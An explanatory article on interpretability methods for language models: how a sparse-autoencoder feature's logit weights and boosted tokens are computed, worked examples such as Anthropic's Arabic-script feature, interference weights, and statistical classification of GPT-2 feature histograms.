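# Logit attribution and boosted tokens: reading what a learned feature does to a language model's next-token predictions

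## How a feature's effect on the next token is calculated

Logit attribution measures how much one internal part of a language model adds to the model's score for a particular next word. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain neural networks by analyzing their internal computations, often apply it to features, which are learned directions in a model's internal activity that are on for some inputs and off for most. A feature might be on whenever the text is in Arabic script, or whenever a sentence describes a cause and its result. One quick way to find out what a feature does to the output, beyond when it is on, is to multiply its direction by the matrix that scores the model's vocabulary and list the words with the highest results. Researchers call these the feature's boosted tokens, promoted tokens, or positive logits. The calculation uses only the model's weights, so it doesn't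 require running the model on any text. How far to trust the list depends on what exactly the multiplication computes.

### Tokens, logits and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the OpenAI model of 2019 on which much of this work began, has a vocabulary of 50,257. Given some text, the model produces one number for every token in the vocabulary. That number is the token's logit, and it can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total:

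p(A) = exp(logit of A) / sum of exp(logit of v) over every token v

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. A single logit is therefore meaningless by itself, but the difference between two logits gives the relative odds of their tokens. The odds of A against B equal exp(logit of A − logit of B). In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) used the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a" with Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model. Their reading of the model put "bug" 20.37 logits above "insect", which is odds of roughly 700 million to one.

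As the model turns text into logits, it keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. In the largest GPT-2, this vector is 1,600 numbers long. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector from a lookup table, and then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward block (also called an MLP), which processes each position separately. Both blocks add their output to the stream rather than overwriting it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*).

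After the last layer, a final normalisation rescales the residual stream vector, and the unembedding matrix turns the result into logits. The unembedding matrix holds one vector per vocabulary token, and a token's logit is the dot product of its vector with the normalised residual stream vector. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to compute their logits, a design known as tied embeddings. Even so, Elhage and colleagues point out that we should not expect unembedding to undo embedding in general, because unembedding scores possible next tokens.

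The dot product of a vector with a sum equals the sum of its dot products with each term. So if the final vector is a sum of contributions, each contribution adds its own share to every logit, and one can compute that share without the others.

### Features and the sparse autoencoder

The contributions of single neurons, the individual units of a feed-forward block, are hard to interpret because one neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Their explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons.

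A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that tries to recover those combinations. It takes a vector x of the model's activations and rebuilds it from a few items out of a large dictionary. For each feature in the dictionary it computes

activation = ReLU(encoder direction · (x − b) + threshold)

where b is a learned offset, the threshold is a learned number, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The feature is off unless x lines up well enough with the encoder direction. The SAE then rebuilds x as

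x ≈ b + sum over features of activation × decoder direction

A feature's encoder direction determines when it turns on, and its decoder direction is the vector it contributes when on. The two directions can differ. Training penalises both the squared error of the rebuilt vector and the total activation, and the second penalty pushes most activations to zero. According to the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the dictionary typically has 16 to 128 times as many features as the model's vector has dimensions.

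That training procedure does not use the model's next-token predictions. Bricken and colleagues rely on this to argue that if a feature is active on Arabic text and its decoder direction also raises the logits of Arabic characters, the match is evidence about the model, because the SAE was not trained on the logits. For the same reason, the training does not guarantee that a feature will have a legible effect on the output.

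### From decoder direction to logit weights

A feature in an SAE on the residual stream, with decoder direction d and activation a at the current position, contributes the vector a × d to the stream. Later layers only add to the stream, so this vector is still one of the terms in the sum that reaches the final normalisation.

The normalisation is the one step that needs an approximation. A common version divides the whole residual vector by its root-mean-square size, written ρ here, and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain γ. An older version, layer norm, also subtracts the vector's mean. Gain and mean subtraction are linear operations and cause no difficulty. Dividing by ρ is different, since ρ depends on the entire vector, the feature's own contribution included. The usual remedy is to hold ρ fixed at some value. The normalisation then becomes linear, and the feature's contribution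 to the logit of token v is

a × [unembedding vector of v · (γ ⊙ d)] / ρ

with ⊙ for coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. The expression in square brackets depends only on the weights of the model and the SAE. It is the feature's logit weight for v. Multiplying γ ⊙ d by the whole unembedding matrix yields the logit weights for the entire vocabulary in one go, and the tokens with the highest values are the boosted tokens. Since ρ is the same for every token, it stretches or shrinks the list without reordering it.

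The exact calculation depends on the set-up. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAE on feed-forward neurons, so they first had to multiply the decoder direction by the feed-forward block's output weights to get a vector in the residual stream. They then applied a projection that removes the mean, a diagonal matrix that approximates the normalisation's scaling, and the unembedding matrix. Finally, they shifted each feature's logit weights so that the median was zero, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) leaves out the normalisation when splitting a logit into contributions from attention and feed-forward blocks. This is convenient, but it can change which tokens rank highest, because the normalisation's gain weights some coordinates more than others.

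Holding ρ fixed at its value for a given prompt still lets the components' contributions add up closely to the model's logit gaps. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a check in which the researchers summed every component's contribution to the logit gap between two candidate answers and compared the total with the gap the model produced. The mean error was 0.045 nats in a Qwen model and 0.048 in SmolLM3, where a nat is one unit of logit difference. Deleting a component would not necessarily change the gap by exactly its contribution, because ρ would change too. Some models, including Gemma-4, also pass their logits through a nonlinear cap after the unembedding, so contributions to the score before the cap do not simply add up to the score after it. He and colleagues left the two Gemma-4 models out of their main comparison for this reason.

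### A model with three tokens

Suppose a model has a two-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of three tokens, with unembedding vectors A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−1, 0). A feature has decoder direction (0.6, 0.8), and the gain and ρ are both 1. The logit weights are then 0.6 for A, 0.8 for B and −0.6 for C, so the feature boosts A and B and suppresses C. Suppose also that everything else in the model leaves the three logits equal, so each token starts with a probability of one third.

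| Activation | Added to the logits of A, B, C | p(A) | p(B) | p(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.6, 0.8, −0.6 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 1.2, 1.6, −1.2 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 2.4, 3.2, −2.4 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.003 |

As the activation increases, B's probability rises throughout. A's probability peaks at about 0.40 when the activation is near 1.3, then declines, and from an activation of about 3.4 it is lower than it was with the feature off. A's logit rises throughout, but B's rises faster, and the probabilities must sum to 1. A's and B's probabilities can both rise while C's still has room to fall, but once C's is near zero, B's can rise only if A's falls.

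The feature multiplies each token's exponentiated logit by exp(activation × logit weight). A token's probability rises only if its factor exceeds the average factor, weighted by the starting probabilities. At activation 4, the factor for A is 11.0 and the average is 11.9, so A's probability falls. A positive score therefore increases a token's logit, but the token's probability also depends on what happens to all the other logits. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu et al., 2022) derives the same multiplicative factor for the vectors in feed-forward blocks, but its conclusion that a positive score increases a token's probability is slightly too strong.

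Whether a token counts as "boosted" depends on where zero is set. Shifting the three logit weights so that their median is zero makes them 0, 0.2 and −1.2, so A no longer counts as boosted, even though every probability in the table stays the same. Setting zero at the median looks much less arbitrary with 50,000 tokens than with three, because a typical feature barely affects most of the vocabulary, so the median token is a sensible stand-in for "no effect".

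Odds behave more simply than probabilities. The odds of A against C are exp(1.2 × activation), so doubling the activation from 2 to 4 squares the odds, from 11 to about 122. A feature's contribution to a logit is proportional to its activation, so its effect on the odds between two tokens grows exponentially. Weak activations therefore do very little. For example, a feature that multiplies some odds by 243 at full strength multiplies them by only 3 at one fifth of that strength. This may partly explain why texts that activate a feature weakly often look unrelated to texts that activate it strongly. The rule covers only what the feature adds to the logits directly, so it applies best to features in a model's final layers.

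### One list, many prompts

A feature's list of boosted tokens is the same for every prompt because it comes from the weights alone. Its logit attribution depends on the prompt and equals its activation on that prompt times the logit weight. Dividing by ρ converts this to true logits. Geva and colleagues make the same distinction for feed-forward vectors, with a "static score" for each token that is independent of the input and a "dynamic coefficient" that the input sets. An SAE activation is never negative, so a prompt can scale the feature's effects on tokens up or down but cannot reverse them.

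A feature with a striking list of boosted tokens may still have little effect on the model's predictions. Bricken and colleagues note that the logit weights might be too small to matter even after multiplication by the activation, or that the feature might be active only where other features have already made its boosted tokens extremely unlikely. In the second case, adding 1.6 to the logit of a token with a probability of one in a million raises that probability to only about five in a million. They also list a poor approximation of the layer norm as a possible source of error.

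Logit weights measure only a feature's direct effect, which is what it adds to the logits straight through the residual stream. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) calls the same measurement on attention heads and neurons direct logit attribution. The indirect effect is what the feature changes through later layers, which take its vector as part of their input. Ablation captures both effects by setting the feature's activation to zero, running the rest of the model and measuring the change in the output. Steering means forcing the activation up or down while the model generates text.

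### Where the method comes from

The idea of reading internal vectors through the output matrix goes back to *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 post by the blogger nostalgebraist, which introduced the "logit lens": converting GPT-2's residual stream at an intermediate layer into logits as if the model had ended there. Partway through "We train GPT-3, an aut", the middle layers favoured "oreceptor" and the later ones favoured the correct "oregressive". Later that year Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, applied the idea to single vectors instead of the whole stream. They multiplied each feed-forward neuron's output vector by the output embedding and compared the top token with the word that followed the text on which that neuron was most active. In the lower ten of the model's sixteen layers the two almost never matched; from layer 11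 the rate rose to 3.5 per cent, against 0.0004 per cent by chance. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues showed algebraically that a simple transformer can be expanded into a sum of paths from input to output. On the shortest, the direct path, a token's embedding is multiplied by the unembedding matrix without passing through any layer. This path can capture only which word tends to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack". A feature's logit weights come from the same kind of product, with the feature's decoder direction in place of the token's embedding. In 2022 Geva and colleagues had graduate students look for themes among the 30 highest-scoring tokens of feed-forward vectors, and found that many vectors promoted recognisable concepts such as breakfast or pronouns.

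As a control, the students in that last study also annotated random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones. In a model trained on Wikipedia text, they tied 55.1 per cent of the top tokens of real vectors to some concept, compared with 22.7 per cent for random vectors. In GPT-2 the figures were 37 and 16 per cent. Real vectors did better, but people who look for a theme in 30 words will often find one even when the words come from a random vector, so a plausible label for a list of boosted tokens is weaker evidence than it seems.

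These methods also all assume that a direction in the residual stream means the same thing halfway through the model as it does at the end. *interpreting GPT* explains this by arguing that there is little reason for layers that add to a stream to change its coordinates. The assumption holds better in some models than in others. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens failed to produce plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and that even where it seems to work, its outputs are hard to interpret because representations drift from layer to layer. Zhang and colleagues accordingly class projecting internal vectors onto the vocabulary as a correlational method that takes little compute and suggests hypotheses to test by ablation.

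### The feature dashboard

Most people see boosted tokens on a feature dashboard, a web page that collects what researchers know about one feature. Bricken and colleagues published a dashboard for every feature they trained. Each shows the tokens with the highest and lowest logit weights, a histogram of activations, and passages that activate the feature at several strengths, with each token coloured by its activation. Underlining marks the tokens that became less or more likely when the researchers ablated the feature.

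The public website Neuronpedia has a dashboard for feature 914 of an SAE that Goodfire trained on the residual stream after layer 50 of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. A language model automatically labelled the feature "cause and effect". The tokens with the highest logit weights include " resulting" (0.18), " effectively" (0.16) and " thus" (0.14), with " leading" and "result" a little lower. "thus" without a leading space has its own unembedding vector, so it is listed separately, at 0.13. The list also includes a garbled string that is the Chinese word for "lead to", and a fragment of Devanagari script (0.14) that has no obvious connection with causes. The feature is active on 0.099 per cent of tokens, and the dashboard draws on 10,000 prompts from a collection of chatbot conversations.

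The label fits, but the feature's direct effect looks narrower than "cause and effect". The boosted words mostly introduce a consequence, while the suppressed tokens include " inducing" (−0.10) and " sparking" (−0.09), which are also words about causing things. A list like this also cannot separate the senses of a word because, as He and colleagues observe of "bug", every sense of a token shares one unembedding vector. The weights are hard to judge without the activations. The gap between " resulting" and " being", the most suppressed token, is 0.28. With ρ set to 1, an activation of 1 would multiply the odds of " resulting" over " being" by 1.3, and an activation of 10 would multiply them by 16. About thirty of Llama-3.3-70B's 80 layers come after this feature, and the dashboard's logit weights do not include those layers' effects on its contribution.

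## An Arabic-script feature in a one-layer model

A dashboard can show that a feature's boosted tokens resemble the passages that activate it, but not whether the boosts matter to the model's predictions. Bricken and colleagues tested this for a handful of features, most thoroughly for one that activates on Arabic script. They call it A/1/3450, meaning feature 3450 from SAE run 1 on transformer A.

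Transformer A has a single layer, which consists of an attention block followed by a feed-forward block of 512 neurons. Its residual stream is 128 numbers long. The researchers trained it on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text and code. They then trained the SAE to rebuild the 512 neuron activations from 4,096 features.

In a one-layer model, only the final normalisation and the unembedding come after the feed-forward block adds its output to the residual stream. No later layer can transform the feature's vector or move it to another position, so the feature's direct effect on the next-token logits is its whole effect. This effect is almost proportional to the feature's activation, and only the normalisation makes it deviate. Because the SAE was not trained on the logits, a match between the feature's inputs and its outputs also counts as independent evidence.

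### When the feature is on

To find out how reliably Arabic script turns the feature on, the researchers needed a measure of "Arabic script" that didn't depend on the SAE. They gave each string s the score

log [ P(s | Arabic script) / P(s) ]

which is high when the string is much more likely in Arabic-script text than in the training data as a whole. Arabic is a convenient test case because Unicode, the standard that numbers the world's characters, keeps Arabic letters in their own blocks, where a program can easily recognise them. Punctuation that Arabic shares with other scripts counts as non-Arabic.

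Arabic script makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature is active, about 620 times its overall share. That proportion rises from 25 per cent when the feature is barely active to 98 per cent when the activation is above 5. Most activations on other tokens are therefore weak and add little to the logits.

The feature is less reliable in the other direction, since it is off on some Arabic text. In a random sample, it was off on five occurrences of "ال", the Arabic equivalent of "the", and a different feature, A/1/3134, was on in exactly those places. Other misses come from tokenization. The tokenizer splits many Arabic letters into two single-byte tokens, so ث becomes \xd8 followed by \xab. A/1/3450 is typically on only at the second byte, while A/1/3399 is on at the first. Both misses and false alarms lower the correlation between the feature's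 activation and the Arabic-script score, which was 0.74 over 40 million tokens.

### What the feature boosts

The feature's logit weights, with their median set to zero, form two peaks. Most of the vocabulary is in the large peak around zero. A much smaller peak far to the right contains Arabic characters and tokens that help to spell them, especially \xd8 and \xd9, which are often the first byte of an Arabic letter.

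These bytes fit the feature's position in the text as well as its topic. The feature is on where a letter has just ended, and in Arabic text the next token is then often a whole letter or the first byte of one. Second bytes such as \xab would fit the topic equally well, but they would be wrong at that position. The Hebrew features in the same SAE are split in a similar way. One boosts \xd7, the first byte of most Hebrew letters, and another is on at \xd7 and boosts the bytes that complete the letter.

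### Testing the boosts on real text

The logit weights could still exaggerate the feature's effect. Bricken and colleagues give three reasons: the weights may be too small, other features may already have ruled out the boosted tokens, or the approximation of the normalisation may be poor. All three problems arise between the weights and the final probabilities, so the researchers looked for the effect in the probabilities.

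Their first check was ablation. At each token of a passage, they subtracted the feature's activation times its decoder direction from the neuron activations. This left everything else unchanged, including the part of the activations that the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Replacing the neuron activations with the SAE's full output would make one feature's effect hard to see, because that replacement alone loses 21 per cent of the improvement in prediction that the feed-forward block provides.

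The feature was active at every token in one short passage. Ablating it made the model worse at predicting all the Arabic-script tokens and better at predicting a full stop. Passages with about half that activation showed the same pattern with smaller effects. The only tokens the feature made less likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts. Some loss of this kind is expected, since boosting Arabic letters takes probability from a full stop even where a full stop comes next.

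This check scores the model only on tokens that came next in the text. It therefore confirms that the feature helps predict Arabic where Arabic follows, but it provides little evidence about boosted tokens that never come next.

For the second check, the researchers sampled text from the model with the feature pinned at its highest observed activation. They started from the prefix "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10", which would normally be followed by more numbers. The model produced text that matched their interpretation of the feature. The prefix gives no reason to expect Arabic script, so at this activation the feature's weights must be large enough to outweigh everything in the model that favoured more numbers.

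Pinning also puts the model in a state it would hardly ever reach on its own, since the feature is normally off in a list of numbers. Pinning shows what the feature can do, but the ablations are needed to show that the feature does the same in ordinary text. Researchers have since used the same kind of intervention in larger models. In *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025), changing one SAE feature at one layer was enough to shift the language Gemma models wrote in.

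### The closest neuron

The SAE would have added little if the model already had an Arabic neuron. Bricken and colleagues looked for one by searching the 20 passages that most activate each neuron. Only one neuron had any Arabic script in its top 20, and those were one Arabic passage, 18 in English and one in Cyrillic. The feature's decoder direction is also spread widely across the neurons, with 27 coefficients of magnitude 0.1 or more, the three largest of which are negative.

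Neuron 489 is the one whose activations correlate best with the feature's. It responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic is only a small part of the text that activates it. The tokens with its highest logit weights include many Russian and Korean ones, while the weights of Arabic tokens are only slightly positive on the whole and sometimes negative. Neuron 489 is also the neuron that correlates best with the Hebrew feature, though the correlation is just 0.1. The researchers think that sharing a neuron between languages is a sensible use of superposition, because a text is rarely in two languages at once and the model seldom has to tell them apart using that neuron alone.

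The two views also agree for neuron 489, since its activating passages and its logit weights both show a mixture of languages. Agreement between the views therefore does not guarantee that a unit represents a single concept.

### A twin with different logit weights

If the Arabic feature reflects something that models generally learn, it should also appear in another model. The researchers trained a second transformer, B, on the same data from a different random starting point, and trained an SAE on it too. They then compared the activations of the new SAE's features with those of A/1/3450 over 41 million tokens. The best match, B/1/1334, was also an Arabic-script feature, with a correlation of 0.91.

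The correlation between the two features' logit weights was only 0.23. In a plot of one set of weights against the other, the Arabic tokens clustered at high weights in both models. The rest of the vocabulary formed a large cloud around zero, where the two sets of weights were almost unrelated.

A low correlation over the whole vocabulary is compatible with strong agreement about the tokens that matter. Suppose that a share q of the vocabulary gets the same large weight m in both models, and that every token also gets random noise with standard deviation s, independent between the models. The correlation is then

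R / (R + 1), where R = q(1 − q) × m² / s²

If the shared tokens are 1 per cent of the vocabulary and m is 5.5 times s, R is 0.30 and the correlation is 0.23. A gap of 5.5 standard deviations would be obvious on a histogram, but the correlation is low because the other 99 per cent of tokens contribute only noise.

A more extreme pair of features activates on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE that appears in citations such as "@pone.0082392". Both features predict the full stop that comes next. Their activations have a correlation of 0.98, but their logit weights are negatively correlated. The full stop is the only token with a high weight in both models, so nearly all of the weights being compared have no visible purpose.

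To compare features' effects on real text, the researchers multiplied each feature's activation at a token by its logit weight for the token that actually came next. Feature pairs with similar activations usually had similar scores too. Some of that similarity is expected because the score includes the activation. But if the paired features had boosted unrelated tokens, multiplying by the weights would have removed the similarity.

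Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a summary of the same research, describes the features as largely universal between models. This is much truer of when the features activate than of their full lists of logit weights. The median feature in A/1 has an activation correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in the other model, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

### Weight interference

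Bricken and colleagues attribute the cloud around zero to "weight interference". Transformer A has only 128 dimensions for the unembedding vectors of its whole vocabulary. The vectors cannot all be at right angles to each other, so a feature that raises the logits of Arabic tokens will also slightly change the logits of many unrelated ones. In the three-token model of the previous section, for example, A's vector is (1, 0) and C's is (−1, 0), so any feature that adds 0.6 to A's logit must subtract 0.6 from C's, whether or not this improves the predictions. In 128 dimensions the unwanted overlaps are smaller, with the cosine between two random directions typically around 0.09 in absolute value. The model might perform better with all these weights at zero, but it has too few dimensions for that to be possible.

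In 2023 this was a hypothesis. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, tested whether it could produce the observed patterns. They trained a very small network to squeeze 100 inputs into 20 dimensions and then recover them:

output = ReLU(WᵀW × input + b)

Here W is the matrix that compresses the inputs, and WᵀW contains the weight from every input to every output. Ideally each input would affect only its own output, so we know in advance which weights are useful. The histogram of the weights had a large peak at zero and a small group to the right, much like the Hebrew feature's. In two copies of the model trained from different random starts, the useful weights were clearly positive in both, and the remaining weights were independent between copies.

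The authors describe the work as very preliminary, and they stopped training early because this gave a better match to the 2023 plots. The work shows that interference could have produced those plots, but it doesn't establish that it did.

More direct evidence comes from Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, who measured interference in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. Their model has no normalisation, so its logit weights are exact. They called a weight harmful if removing it improved the model's average predictions. They also estimated how much each weight shifts the output probabilities, which for a weight w from a feature to a token is

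½ × w² × average of [activation² × p × (1 − p)]

where p is the probability that the model gives the token. The score is close to zero if the weight is small or the feature is rarely on. It is also close to zero if the token's probability stays near zero whenever the feature is on. The formula therefore puts a number on the first two ways in which logit weights can overstate a feature's effect, and leaving out the normalisation rules out the third.

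One clear case of interference involves no learned features. Along the direct path from input to output, the token "IN" gives its largest boost to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight can only make the predictions worse. It persists because other parts of the model nearly always outweigh it, and its estimated effect is about a thousand times smaller than those of the most effective weights from "IN". The weight connects one token directly to another, so a badly trained SAE can't be the cause.

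The results for learned features were mixed. A feature for Chinese text behaved much like the Arabic feature in transformer A. It gave its largest weights to the Chinese full stop and the first bytes of Chinese characters, and these weights improved the model's predictions. Another feature was active mainly at the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights went to Arabic-script tokens. Those weights slightly harmed the model's predictions. Someone who saw only this feature's top tokens could easily mistake it for an Arabic feature.

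Useful weights and noise can overlap in size, so ignoring small weights doesn't solve the problem. In transformer A they overlap for a feature that is on in base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The token "fr" can be part of a base64 string or an abbreviation for French. This ambiguity is one reason for the feature to boost "fr" only slightly, which puts its weight close to the noise. The Arabic feature is unusually easy to read because most tokens either belong to Arabic script or don't. Bricken and colleagues say they picked it, along with features for DNA sequences, base64 and Hebrew, because a simple program can recognise the relevant text.

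### Can an explanation predict the boosted tokens?

The researchers also ran an automated test across many features to see how far the agreement extends beyond such convenient cases. They had Anthropic's model Claude 2 write a short explanation of each feature. In a separate conversation, they gave Claude the explanation and 100 tokens, and asked whether each token would plausibly come next after the feature was on. Half of the tokens were random, and half had roughly the 10th to 60th highest logit weights. Guessing would get 50 per cent right. Claude averaged 74 per cent for features and 58 per cent for neurons.

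The test is not fully independent, because Claude wrote its explanations after seeing each feature's highest and lowest logit-weight tokens as well as 49 text examples. The researchers therefore left the top ten boosted tokens out of the test, but someone who has seen ten Arabic tokens at the top of a list can still guess that the next fifty will include more. So the 74 per cent shows that one explanation can usually cover both the activating text and a good part of the boosted tokens. The test doesn't measure how well Claude would have done from the text examples alone.

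The human scoring has a similar limitation. One author, who did not know which items were features and which were neurons, interpreted each from its boosted tokens and activating text together. Up to 3 of the 14 points were for the interpretation's consistency with those same tokens. The median score was 12 for features, which were scored at separate levels of activation, and 0 for neurons.

A control experiment gives the best reason to include boosted tokens in such tests. The researchers shuffled the entries within each of transformer A's weight matrices, which destroyed what the model had learned, and trained an SAE on the result. Claude then explained the new features and predicted where they would be on. Its median score was higher than for the real model's features. Many of the shuffled model's features were on for one particular token wherever it appeared, which made them easy to explain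 and predict. When Claude predicted boosted tokens instead, its median score was 50 per cent for the shuffled model, the same as guessing, and 74 per cent for the real one.

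## Features of GPT-2 small read from all their logit weights

A list of ten boosted tokens covers 0.02 per cent of GPT-2's vocabulary, and the other 50,247 logit weights can follow a pattern that the ten do not show. Bricken and colleagues plotted every weight of their Arabic feature. *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* (Bloom and Lin, 2024) did this for every feature in an SAE and used statistics to sort the histograms. It is an early, informal study of GPT-2 small, an old model with 12 layers. The SAE has 24,576 features and reads the residual stream just before layer 8, counting from 0, so the logit weights leave out any effects the features have through the last four layers.

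### Measuring the shape of a histogram

For most features the histogram looks roughly like a normal curve with a few outliers, and the outliers on the right are often related words. Feature 6649 is typical, with outliers that have to do with statistics. Other histograms have two peaks or lean to one side. Bloom and Lin described each one with three numbers. If w is a logit weight and μ is the feature's average weight, then

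standard deviation σ = square root of the average of (w − μ)²

skewness = average of ((w − μ) / σ)³

kurtosis = average of ((w − μ) / σ)⁴

The standard deviation measures how widely the weights spread. Skewness is positive when the longer tail is on the right, among the boosted tokens, and negative when it is on the left. Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails are. It uses the fourth power of each weight's distance from the average, which makes it very sensitive to outliers. A token 15 standard deviations from the average counts 50,625 times as much as a token one standard deviation away. A normal curve has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. Some researchers subtract the 3 and call the result excess kurtosis.

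An invented example shows why one number isn't enough. Suppose every token's weight is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a feature adds a fixed boost to one group of tokens. The group sizes below are Bloom and Lin's counts for GPT-2 or are calculated from them, except for the group of 20.

| Boosted group | Share of vocabulary | Boost | Standard deviation | Skewness | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
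| None | 0% | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Any 20 tokens | 0.04% | 15 | 1.04 | 1.2 | 19.9 |
| 2,775 tokens in all capitals | 5.5% | 3 | 1.21 | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| 17,122 tokens without a leading space | 34% | 3 | 1.74 | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| 33,135 tokens with a leading space | 66% | 3 | 1.74 | −0.4 | 2.3 |

A strong boost to 20 tokens barely changes the standard deviation but raises the kurtosis more than sixfold. A boost to a third of the vocabulary increases the standard deviation and brings the kurtosis below that of a normal curve.

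### Four classes of feature

Bloom and Lin plotted skewness against kurtosis for every feature, coloured the points by standard deviation, and inspected features from different parts of the plot. They proposed four classes:

- Local context features have high kurtosis and usually a low standard deviation. They boost one token or a small set, and the most extreme ones boost closing brackets or closing quotation marks.
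- Partition features have a high standard deviation, positive skewness and low kurtosis. They boost roughly half the vocabulary and suppress the rest, depending on whether a token starts with a space or a capital letter.
- Prediction features have high skewness and a middling standard deviation, between 0.03 and 0.07. They boost a broad but recognisable set, such as digits or one form of verb.
- Suppression features have negative skewness and low kurtosis, which suggests that they lower the logits of a set of tokens.

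Bloom and Lin doubt that there is a clear boundary between partition and suppression features, and the last two rows of the table suggest why. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so boosting every token with a leading space is the same as suppressing every token without one. The two rows therefore describe the same kind of split in the vocabulary, but in opposite directions, and the sign of the skewness depends on which side is larger.

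The classes adapt earlier work on neurons in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024), which multiplied neurons' output weights by the unembedding matrix and found prediction, suppression and partition neurons. One prediction neuron in GPT-2 medium boosts whole numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years. One suppression neuron lowers the logits of tokens that contain an opening bracket, and one partition neuron separates tokens with a leading space from those without. These suppression neurons have high kurtosis because they act strongly on a small set of tokens, whereas Bloom and Lin's suppression features have low kurtosis.

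Gurnee and colleagues compared five copies of GPT-2 medium trained from different random starts. In all five, prediction neurons became more common from about halfway through the model, until a sudden shift towards suppression neurons at the very end. The neurons that suppress years were active far more often when the next token was a year. The researchers guess that these neurons are active when a year is plausible but uncertain, and that they correct the predictions of other neurons. Someone who saw only the suppressed tokens might wrongly expect such a neuron to be active where no year was coming.

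Bloom and Lin did not count the features in each class or set exact thresholds. Later work on neurons shows how much such counts depend on the researcher's choices. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) fixed the number of partition neurons at 1,000, which gave a variance threshold of 0.0007. It then set an excess kurtosis threshold of about 231 for prediction and suppression neurons, high enough to keep those classes from overlapping with the partition neurons.

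Later work uses kurtosis itself as a measure of interpretability. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) compared random neurons with neurons from the same layers that earlier researchers had linked to single concepts. The median concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90 per cent of the random neurons in Llama-2-7B and 95 per cent in OLMo-7B. This comparison is partly circular, because the concept neurons were already known for coherent lists of tokens. Avrahamy and colleagues also found that kurtosis rises sharply early in the training of a newer OLMo model, so it reflects something the model learns. But some features with low kurtosis, such as partition features, still do something simple and easy to describe.

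### Token set enrichment analysis

The three statistics describe a histogram but don't identify the tokens in it. Bloom and Lin adapted gene set enrichment analysis to identify them. Biologists use this test to check whether a known group of genes, such as those involved in insulin signalling, is unusually active or inactive in people with a disease. Their version, token set enrichment analysis, replaces the genes with tokens and ranks them by logit weight.

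The researcher first chooses sets of tokens that a feature might boost, such as all tokens made of digits. For each feature and set, a program goes through the tokens from the highest logit weight to the lowest and keeps a running sum. The sum rises at every token in the set and falls at every other token. In the simplest version, it rises by 1 divided by the number of tokens in the set and falls by 1 divided by the number of tokens outside it. The sum's largest distance from zero is the enrichment score. The researcher plots the scores of many features, picks out the highest and checks those features by hand.

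In a vocabulary of ten tokens, a feature might rank the three tokens of a set first, second and fourth. Each token in the set then adds 1/3, and each of the other seven subtracts 1/7.

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the set? | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Running sum | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0 |

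At each rank, the sum equals the share of the set passed so far minus the share of all other tokens passed so far. It peaks at rank 4, where it is 3/3 − 1/7, or about 0.86. If the three tokens were at the bottom of the ranking, the sum would fall below zero first, and its lowest point would indicate suppression.

Three tokens can occupy ten ranks in 120 ways, and four of those give a peak of at least 0.86, so a random ranking would score this high one time in thirty. Bloom and Lin did not do this kind of calculation for their real scores or propose a threshold for significance. This matters because they tested 5,000 features against five sets in their first plot alone. At a rate of one in thirty, those 25,000 comparisons would produce more than 800 high scores by chance.

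The score is the same quantity as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions. For the 33,135 tokens with a leading space, the usual formula makes any score above about 0.013 significant at the 5 per cent level. A significance threshold would not have been enough, because with sets this large even a tiny difference in the weights would be significant. Researchers also need to decide how large a score has to be to matter.

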